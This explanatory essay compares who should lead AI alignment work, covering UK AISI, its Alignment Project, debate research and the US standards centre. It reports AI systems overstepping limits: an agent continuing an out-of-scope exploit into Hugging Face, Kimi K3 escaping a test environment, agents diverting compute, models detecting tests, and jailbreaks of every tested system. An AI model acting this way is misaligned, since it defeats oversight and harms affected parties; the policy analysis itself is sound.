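# Who should solve AI value alignment: governments, sponsored research groups or companies

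## What the question asks and what any institution would need

AI value alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend and value, including in situations its training did not cover. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. Companies, universities, charities and government institutes now employ people to work on this problem. Which of them can credibly lead the research is a practical question, because different institutions hold the money, the computers and the legal authority.

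Alignment can fail because a system has the wrong goal. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an artificial player in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that was rewarded for points, so it circled endlessly to build up a high score and never finished the race. A more serious failure occurs when a system recognizes a limit and crosses it anyway. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes the written reasoning of one of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. The agent noted that the exploit was outside its intended scope, added that its peers were doing it, and carried on. It isn't obvious that a better-worded instruction would have stopped it.

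### A technical problem and a normative one

Gabriel divides alignment into two parts. The technical part is getting a system to pursue a given aim, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The normative part is deciding whose values the aim should express, and by what procedure. A system could follow a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, or the person's preferences, interests or moral values. These differ when someone asks for help with a plan that will hurt them.

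Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the idea that engineers can build a machine that will accept any set of values and society can fill in the values later. Much of modern AI trains a system to maximise a numerical reward over time, which looks a lot like utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. Rights are harder to express this way, because a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do. An engineer who picks a training method may therefore have already narrowed the choice of values. Letting the system learn values from human behaviour doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody still has to decide whose behaviour goes into the data. Gabriel's claim is tentative and rests on the methods of 2020, but a later review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), comes to a similar view, that separating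 the technical work from the choice of values is convenient for narrowing a research paper but hides how the two interact. If that is right, a parliament or an ethics panel cannot simply add the values at the end of someone else's technical project.

Researchers have not agreed on what "value alignment" means, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) states. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that the term covers three ideals: systems that do their tasks reliably, systems that don't worsen undesirable trends in society, and future systems that don't pursue harmful goals of their own and take over. These ideals can conflict. Reducing a chatbot's tendency to make things up looks like progress to someone worried about misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes a possibly misaligned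 system more competent without making it any safer. A funder therefore has to ask which ideal an institution is pursuing when it says it works on alignment.

Großmann argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, partly because human values conflict and change, and partly because of results in computer science. No procedure can decide in every case whether a sufficiently general program has a given non-trivial property, and alignment is such a property. As he acknowledges, these are worst-case results, and narrow objectives remain achievable under restricted conditions, so the mathematics does not rule out useful assurance about a particular system. His point about changing values and surroundings is harder to dismiss. It suggests that alignment, like public health, needs continuing work, so an institution that leads it has to last.

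### Three kinds of institution and three jobs

A government body is part of the state, or is funded mainly by it, and answers to ministers or a legislature. An example is the UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the British science ministry. A sponsored research group is usually a non-profit funded by grants or gifts from foundations, governments or companies. A frontier company trains frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. These categories overlap, since a sponsored group can get most of its money from a government, and OpenAI started out on donations. The differences that matter for this comparison are who pays for the work and who has the power to stop it.

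People who argue about these institutions often confuse three different jobs. Research means finding methods that make systems more aligned. Oversight means inspecting, testing or regulating what developers do. Standard-setting means writing an agreed specification or test for checking a product or process. For example, a researcher invents a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its user. A standards committee decides what test the detector must pass and how often it may miss. An inspector then uses the detector to test a new model and, where the law allows, can delay its release.

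Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. An excellent inspectorate may never invent anything, and the inventor of a detector may have no power to make anyone use it. A government that builds a testing body does not take the lead in alignment research by doing so. The two are easy to confuse because the same experiment can serve both research and regulation. A test that reveals a dangerous tendency in a model is a research finding and also a reason for a regulator to act.

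### Why companies may leave some of the work undone

The standard economic argument for paying for alignment from outside the companies treats safety as a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something available to all, which one person can use without leaving less for others. A published alignment method fits this definition well, because other laboratories can use it without depleting it, and the laboratory that developed it cannot easily stop them.

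Suppose, for example, that a safety method costs 30 to develop and is worth 100 to society, but its developer captures only 20 of that value. The developer would lose 10, so it doesn't start the project, and society misses a net gain of 70. A grant of slightly more than 10 would change the decision. If the method also helped sell the product and brought in another 15, the developer would earn 35 against a cost of 30 and would go ahead without public money. A grant would then mostly replace money that the company would have spent anyway.

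Competing companies may also free-ride on one another. Suppose four companies would each gain 20 from the original method, not counting sales. If they split the cost at 7.5 each, each would come out 12.5 ahead. But a company that waits while the other three pay gains the full 20 without paying anything. Blomquist and colleagues expect free-riding among countries and research institutions as well as companies.

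A developer captures little of the benefit of making its products safer, partly because buyers often can't tell how safe a product is and safety failures also hurt people who never bought it (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many harms from AI are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Research also costs money up front, and rivals benefit from its results. This is the usual justification for public science grants, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes for the same reason that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory AI safety research.

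*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Extra safety training by the supplier helps every agency, but the supplier recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes.

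*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a kind of catastrophe. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, the agents divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, and more diversion makes a loss that hits everybody more likely. Each investor treats the chance of that loss as given, although investors together determine it. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in his own name, finds that simply spending more on verifying agents' actions does not necessarily make people better off, because side effects on wages weaken the agents' incentive to do useful work. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make them better off. With two industries in the model, however, the market can invest too little in AI in one of them.

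Both models explain how a developer might end up with 20 out of 100, but neither measures the gap, and nobody has shown that the true figure isn't 50. Some safety work also makes systems more capable, a complication in the other direction that Blomquist and colleagues call safety-capability entanglement. Human feedback training, for example, teaches a model both to refuse harmful requests and to write better summaries. Much alignment work therefore falls under the second case of the illustration, where it pays for itself, and the argument for companies leading starts from this.

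Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, estimates that the world spends at most $400 million a year on alignment. He describes this as a back-of-the-envelope figure. It combines an outside estimate of $176 million for donors, industry and universities, another $100 million for government safety institutes, and a generous margin for error. The institutes also test models, so the total includes oversight as well as research. Venture capitalists put $131.5 billion into AI start-ups in 2024, more than three hundred times as much, but a small total does not by itself prove a shortfall. That would depend on what the next $100 million would buy, and whether a company was about to fund the same work anyway.

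### Which alignment work public money should buy

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) addresses that problem most directly. It is written for governments, international organisations and foundations that want to fund alignment in the public interest. It defines alignment more narrowly than the definition above, as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Alignment in this sense both reduces risk and makes a system more useful, and the same technique often does both. Where techniques differ in how much they do each, the paper argues that public-interest funders should favour work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. The risks it considers are large-scale accidents, where a system does something nobody wanted, and misuse, where a user gets it to do something its developer did not want.

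Their main reason is that companies will pay for usefulness anyway. Competition discourages spending on risk reduction, because the money could be used to get ahead instead. Developers can also watch a product improve on a benchmark, but they get little evidence of progress against a rare disaster. And companies may keep much of the benefit of a system while bearing a smaller share of the damage from a catastrophe, though Guest and colleagues say they have not tried to measure this imbalance.

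Their examples of work with a promising ratio include making systems averse to gaining more power than a task needs, detecting when a system behaves in a novel way, and building "model organisms", which are deliberately misaligned models that researchers can study in the laboratory. They offer these examples tentatively, and some of their own reviewers disagreed with them. They also don't want funders to refuse everything that makes AI more useful, since the more a funder spends, the more it has to support work with a less promising ratio.

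Most of the paper concerns ways in which well-meant funding can backfire. Guest and colleagues describe four.

Alignment work may speed up AI capabilities more than it improves safeguards, which Guest and colleagues call the relative progress problem. A safer product earns more, and the earnings pay for a more powerful model. Some researchers may also present capabilities work as alignment to get funding, which is easy when programmes are vaguely defined. Guest and colleagues suggest that applicants explain in detail how a project reduces risk, and that outside experts look for flaws in the explanation. They also raise the possibility of sharing some findings that could do harm as well as good only with people who build safeguards, but acknowledge that this would make the findings harder to check.

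Funding can also produce a false sense of security. A method may make a system look aligned when it is not, or work on today's models and fail on stronger ones. When the paper appeared, it could still describe deliberate deception by an AI system as hypothetical, but that description quickly became outdated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors, treats behaviour that undermines human control as a major obstacle to safety testing in practice. It points in particular to models that can tell when someone is testing them.

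The dangerous valley problem is less intuitive, so an example may help (these numbers are invented too). Releasing a certain system would earn its developer 10 and bring society as a whole 20. A catastrophe would cost the developer 100 and society 1,000. The developer therefore gains from release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. At a 20% chance, the developer does not release the system. If a public grant then pays for alignment work that cuts the chance to 5%, the developer's expected gain is 5, so it releases the system, and society's expected loss is 30. The work has made the system four times safer but left everyone else worse off than if it had never been done. If the work had continued until the chance was 1%, society's expected gain would have been 10.

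Finally, there is the bad principal problem. The principal is whoever the system is aligned with. If the principal is a government intent on mass surveillance, better alignment makes the system more useful for that purpose.

The remedies that Guest and colleagues propose for these last two problems are mostly licences for developing or releasing risky systems, control over large computing clusters, and tight security around model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone stealing a model needs. These measures are not research, and a body that only gives grants cannot carry them out. The paper offers an argument without data, and a funder who followed it exactly would still have to estimate a ratio that experts dispute. But it is a better guide than the public-good argument alone, which implies that more alignment research is always welcome.

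### Five tests

A funder also has to ask whether an institution is well placed to do the work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) raises this question but leaves it for others to answer. Five tests can help, and an institution can partly pass any of them.

Any institution working on alignment first needs access to frontier models. Without it, the institution may spend years on problems that the newest systems no longer have and miss the ones they do. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders get access at the developer's discretion, and often only "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read the outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ranks full "white-box" access to a model's internal workings as the most accurate basis for evaluation, but also as the greatest security risk, since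 it could help someone reconstruct the model. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to restrict this access, though they may also have less legitimate ones.

Any institution would also need lasting money and staff, because a group that loses its budget or its best people every few years cannot finish work that takes a decade. Competition for both is uneven. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Those sums cover all AI research, so they show who can outbid whom for researchers, not how much anyone spends on alignment.

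An institution also needs freedom to publish bad news. Without it, the people who decide whether to release a system hear only about the successes and gain a false sense of security. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that commercial incentives may keep companies from investigating or publicising findings that would hurt their products. But the requirement applies to every institution. A ministry can dislike an embarrassing result, a grantee can worry about renewal, and an outside tester may have signed a confidentiality agreement to get access.

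The fourth test is whether the institution has a way to get developers to adopt its methods, because unused methods don't protect anyone. Casper and colleagues report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers adopt them.

The last requirement is legitimacy in choosing values, which belongs to the normative half of alignment. An institution without it imposes the values of a few people on everyone its systems affect. Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse, rather than for the true morality. One candidate is human rights, and another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favours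 principles from a fair process of social deliberation, and points to experiments in drawing them from representative samples of the public. Current practice falls short of this. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics principles in which companies and private industry had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented. Großmann objects that a fair process only moves the problem, because people will disagree about what is fair. He is right, but legislatures and courts routinely deal with disagreement over procedure, and an institution can at least show who took part in the choice and how those who lost the argument can reopen it.

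## The UK AI Security Institute: alignment research inside a government

The British government set up its AI institute to test models, and the institute's alignment research grew out of that work. In April 2023 ministers launched the Foundation Model Taskforce. That November, at the close of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The government gave it the task of testing frontier models before and after release, for dangers ranging from misinformation to humanity losing control of AI (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, 2023). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

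### Hiring, budget and access

UK AISI reports on its *About* page that it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing. It describes itself as a start-up inside government. Departments normally pay digital specialists within a common framework, but when UK AISI advertised for its alignment team in 2025, it placed the job outside that framework because of the technical expertise required.

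This approach brought in people who could have stayed at the companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he wrote that coordination on AI was important and that too little effort was going into it.

The institute relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, because British law gives it no power to demand them. At the Bletchley summit, eight companies agreed to "deepen" the access they gave to future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Safety Institute* (2023). Voluntary agreements have still secured wide access. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, as IBTimes UK reported in *Britain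 Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* (2026).

A month later, Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* (2026) relays this report and quotes a letter in which UK AISI acknowledged that nobody outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

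It is unclear how much access the institute had lost. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) states that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US. But *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express, 2026) notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan didn't promise that the access would last, and said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

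Ministers have said they will legislate if they need to. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, pointed out that their October proposals contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026).

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also pays outsiders to do alignment research through the Alignment Project, a fund that opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), the UK government offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors would also put venture capital into alignment start-ups.

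In its listing for *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI prioritized two questions about preventing harm. The first was how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which researchers call control. The second was how to design systems that do not attempt such actions, which is closer to alignment as defined above. The government mostly did not address whose values a system should express, although it has a better claim than most institutions to do so.

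The backers included British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, venture investors and four large companies. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined at the launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft followed in February 2026. The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), put the total at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, or about a fifth of the fund. The four companies' combined share must be higher, but the announcements give no figures for Anthropic or Microsoft and don't make clear whether the total includes Amazon's computing credits.

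A fund like this lets competing companies share the cost of alignment research instead of free-riding on one another. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said when the company joined that no single organisation would solve the hardest problems and that the field needed independent teams testing different assumptions.

Applications closed on 10 September 2025, six weeks after the launch. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects from eight countries received funding, or about one application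 in thirteen.

UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025) scheduled the results of the first sift for 17 September, only a week after the deadline. If the institute kept to that timetable, it must have read the 700 or so rejected applications fairly quickly.

Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's page for *The Alignment Project*, and the average works out at about £450,000. An average grant could pay for a small academic team for a few years, but not for training anything close to a frontier model. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift, the whole fund is about $36 million, roughly a tenth of Fox's estimate of annual world spending on alignment. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, questioned whether safety investment on this scale could keep pace with the industry's growth.

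UK AISI highlighted three projects to show the range of the portfolio. One belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less scope for hidden aims. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help separate fact from opinion.

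Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Other people reviewed the proposals, so this doesn't show favouritism, but UK AISI didn't explain in its announcement how it handled conflicts of interest. Such conflicts would be hard to avoid entirely in a field this small.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead another project, which applies the economics of incentives and information to AI. They are modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also study what happens when a designer chooses what an AI system remembers and forgets, which is rarely possible with people.

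Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but many settings of those numbers can fit the same training data, and nobody can easily predict which one training will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed a method called Energy Conserving Descent so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, researchers might be able to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

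The Stanford project is a good test of Guest and colleagues' rule that public money should favour risk reduction over added usefulness. Silverstein and Ganguli will also examine whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance. Any company would want these improvements, even if it didn't care about alignment. UK AISI's five announced criteria don't include the ratio of safety to capability, or whether somebody else would have funded the work. The institute is aware of the second issue, since in *Grants* (2025) it asks applicants to its smaller Challenge Fund to propose research that would not otherwise happen.

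The institute announced the awards only in February 2026 and describes what the teams plan to do, so it is too early to judge the fund by its results.

### Debate as a training signal

The institute's own alignment team concentrated on theory, particularly debate. Irving and two colleagues had proposed the idea at OpenAI in 2018, before the institute existed. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human or a weaker model judges who won, and training rewards the winner. The method addresses a weakness in training on human feedback, which works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

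Suppose a model claims that 10,000 lines of code contain no security flaw. A judge can't check all of it, but an opposing model rewarded for exposing flaws can point to line 4,212, and the judge then has to understand only that line. Researchers hope that telling a lie will be harder than exposing one, so that honesty earns the most reward.

Debate can fail because a dishonest debater can split a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps and hide an error among them. Finding the error may take more computation than the honest side has. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the rules so that one debater breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided certain stability assumptions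 hold.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, outlines a safety case for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To rely on debate, the developer would have to show that the agent had become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it would stay honest once in use, and that the setting could tolerate a few mistakes. Researchers have not established all of this for any frontier model. The paper is useful because it breaks the argument into claims that people can test separately.

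The larger aim is an asymptotic guarantee, which Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, define as an assurance that a training method will converge to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which all frontier models use. The researchers don't expect to prove one for neural networks, but they hope to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. They acknowledge that debate would be useless if practical training never reached the safe outcomes that exist in theory.

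Irving and colleagues don't claim that any developer trains its frontier models by debate. They write that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies build frontier models, and nothing in their account suggests that the institute's theory has done so.

Control research has fared better. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) recalls that when the institute began working on control, no developer had any defences, so its researchers had to simulate defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that review what their AI agents do without making the agents wait. Irving doesn't claim that the institute caused this, but it was at least working on something that developers later decided they needed, which is not yet true of its work on debate.

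### Departures, reorganisation and new money

In 2026 Irving announced that he would leave for family reasons and because he wanted to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, but would stay on as an adviser. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported in June that researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined with the theory group Timaeus to form a non-profit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. The founders from UK AISI were Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and other members of the alignment team joined them. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving was its first backer, with a $160 million grant.

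Irving called UK AISI his favourite job to date and urged other senior researchers to apply for his position. He had changed his mind about independent research. When he left DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety work he would want to do belonged inside a company, because of the scale and the access to models. He now calls that view a "bad take". Some work does go most smoothly inside a company, such as large-scale reinforcement learning or research that needs full access to a frontier model's internals. But he believes that companies have settled on too narrow a range of approaches and that outside groups can try the others.

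He also says UK AISI's work is sometimes good because it is part of the government and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people.

The alignment theory seems to have depended more on talented researchers than on the government. A mathematical proof about debate doesn't require a minister's backing or access to an unreleased model, so the researchers who wrote it could continue the programme elsewhere. By Irving's account, alignment took up only about a fifth of his time by the end. He spent the rest advising most of the institute's other research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk.

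The plans for the fund also changed. In February 2026 the government and UK AISI had said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. According to the programme's page, the institute is now "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. UK AISI gives no reason there. The departure of the alignment team, which had run the fund, is an obvious possible reason, but no source links the two. That summer the government also abolished the science ministry, whose funding portal applicants had used.

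The abolition came on 22 July, when the institute moved into the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to that department's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, as Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026).

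Other senior people also changed jobs. In August, Henry de Zoete, a technology adviser who had helped establish the institute, became its director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His interim predecessor returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. In September, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would step back as chief technology officer for personal reasons. None of these announcements names a successor to Irving, and it is unclear who now leads the alignment research.

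Money is less of a problem. Shortly before the October 2026 Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, nearly twice its existing annual budget, without specifying how many years the sum would cover. The money is for testing new systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards. Some of the research money may still go to alignment, but the Treasury's description doesn't mention it.

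A public institute can therefore have a secure budget and still lose a research programme. UK AISI's funding survived changes of prime minister and ministry, but much of its expertise in alignment theory depended on a few people whom a non-profit could also hire.

### Company money and voluntary access

The institute accepts OpenAI's money and tests OpenAI's models with the company's permission, so it has reasons not to offend OpenAI. The money is the smaller worry, because OpenAI's £5.6 million went into grants for outside researchers, while the state pays for the institute itself. If OpenAI withdrew, the fund would shrink by about a fifth, but the institute's testers would keep their jobs. OpenAI also said its gift would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* (2026). Grantees hoping for another round might still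 hesitate to embarrass OpenAI, as they might with any large donor.

Control over access gives the companies more leverage, because the institute can't test a model it doesn't have. It has still published unwelcome findings. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* revealed that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried (Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, 2025). The report also credited developers with progress, since the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across the board, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. This is decent evidence that UK AISI can publish bad news about the industry as a whole, but it doesn't show what the institute would do with a finding that could delay one company's most important release, and outsiders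 can't see what it decided not to publish.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that no other public body outside the United States has comparable access. The US government reportedly had priority in September. The reply is persuasive about testing, because under current British law an institute that refused voluntary access on principle would have no access at all, and ministers would know less about the models than they do now.

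It is a weaker defence of the institute as a place to do alignment research, since the institute's work on debate made little use of that access. Legislation would not fully remove the institute's dependence either. Parliament could require companies to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain, which would reduce the companies' leverage over the institute, but it could not stop the White House from asking American companies to keep a model in the United States.

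## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart to UK AISI, at President Joe Biden's direction in November 2023, the same month UK AISI was established. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which also sets encryption standards used around the world. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

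The Trump administration renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026 the White House issued an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The administration then renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

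The 2025 change also gave the centre a new mission. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He promised that the centre would help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure.

### Testing, guidance and voluntary agreements

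Under Lutnick's plan, CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of rival countries and looks for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones. It also writes security guidance, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and opposes foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

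The list does not include alignment research. The plan mentions collaborative research, but on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". Some of that research could help with alignment, and so could a good test, but nobody has given CAISI the job of solving alignment.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 illustrates the difference. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested it together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. This shows how much help the model might give an attacker. In August, the same model escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, according to a letter by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). The escape looks more like an alignment failure. A researcher quoted in the letter said the model was very good at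 pursuing a goal "by any means necessary".

CAISI has had one task that directly concerns the normative question of whose values a system expresses. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results where appropriate. Lutnick's task list has no equivalent for American models.

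Testing methods also need more research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass such a test despite making a huge mistake, such as first booking and cancelling three wrong flights, and the tester would have to read the whole record of its actions to find out. No standard process exists for reviewing these records, and a measurement agency would be well suited to creating one.

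### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI, but he was out of the job within days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and at OpenAI, where he researched alignment, including whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction and had picked someone else while Burns was still completing his entry formalities.

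Only the Post's account gives a reason for the change of mind. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. Both accounts could be true, since the White House could have told the department to change direction.

The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. But the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quotes it, had simply named him the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, also took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but there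 still wasn't one in November.

### The halt in publication

By the end of June, CAISI had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote a letter asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's results, and that its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He addressed the letter to two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, rather than to the commerce secretary, who formally runs the centre.

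Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the White House had ousted both directors, why CAISI could not publish its assessments, and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. His questions relied on press reports, and the department had denied part of their premise by describing Fall's departure as planned. Khanna was particularly concerned about the studies of Chinese propaganda and censorship, which the president had requested in his own plan.

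NIST published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so the halt was not complete that month. But in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

One possible reason for the secrecy is that the government had begun treating model testing as a national security matter. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Budd's letter explains that the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of secret tests of models' cyber capabilities. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI still has a part in the wider testing framework, but the main new powers went to these other agencies.

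Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into a power company's network could help someone do it. That risk justifies withholding the details, but much less often the conclusion. The Kimi K3 assessment, released after the June order, publicly reported that the safeguards had failed. A blanket halt also covers findings without this risk, such as how a Chinese chatbot describes its government.

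### A small budget and a possible increase

CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration asked Congress for $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, up from $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut laboratory programmes at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and a House committee version would cut them slightly further. The update gives no separate House figure for CAISI, so the requested increase may not survive.

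Some of the centre's supporters consider even the larger sum small. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors legislation to make CAISI permanent, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would be slightly more than UK AISI's budget of about $88 million. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

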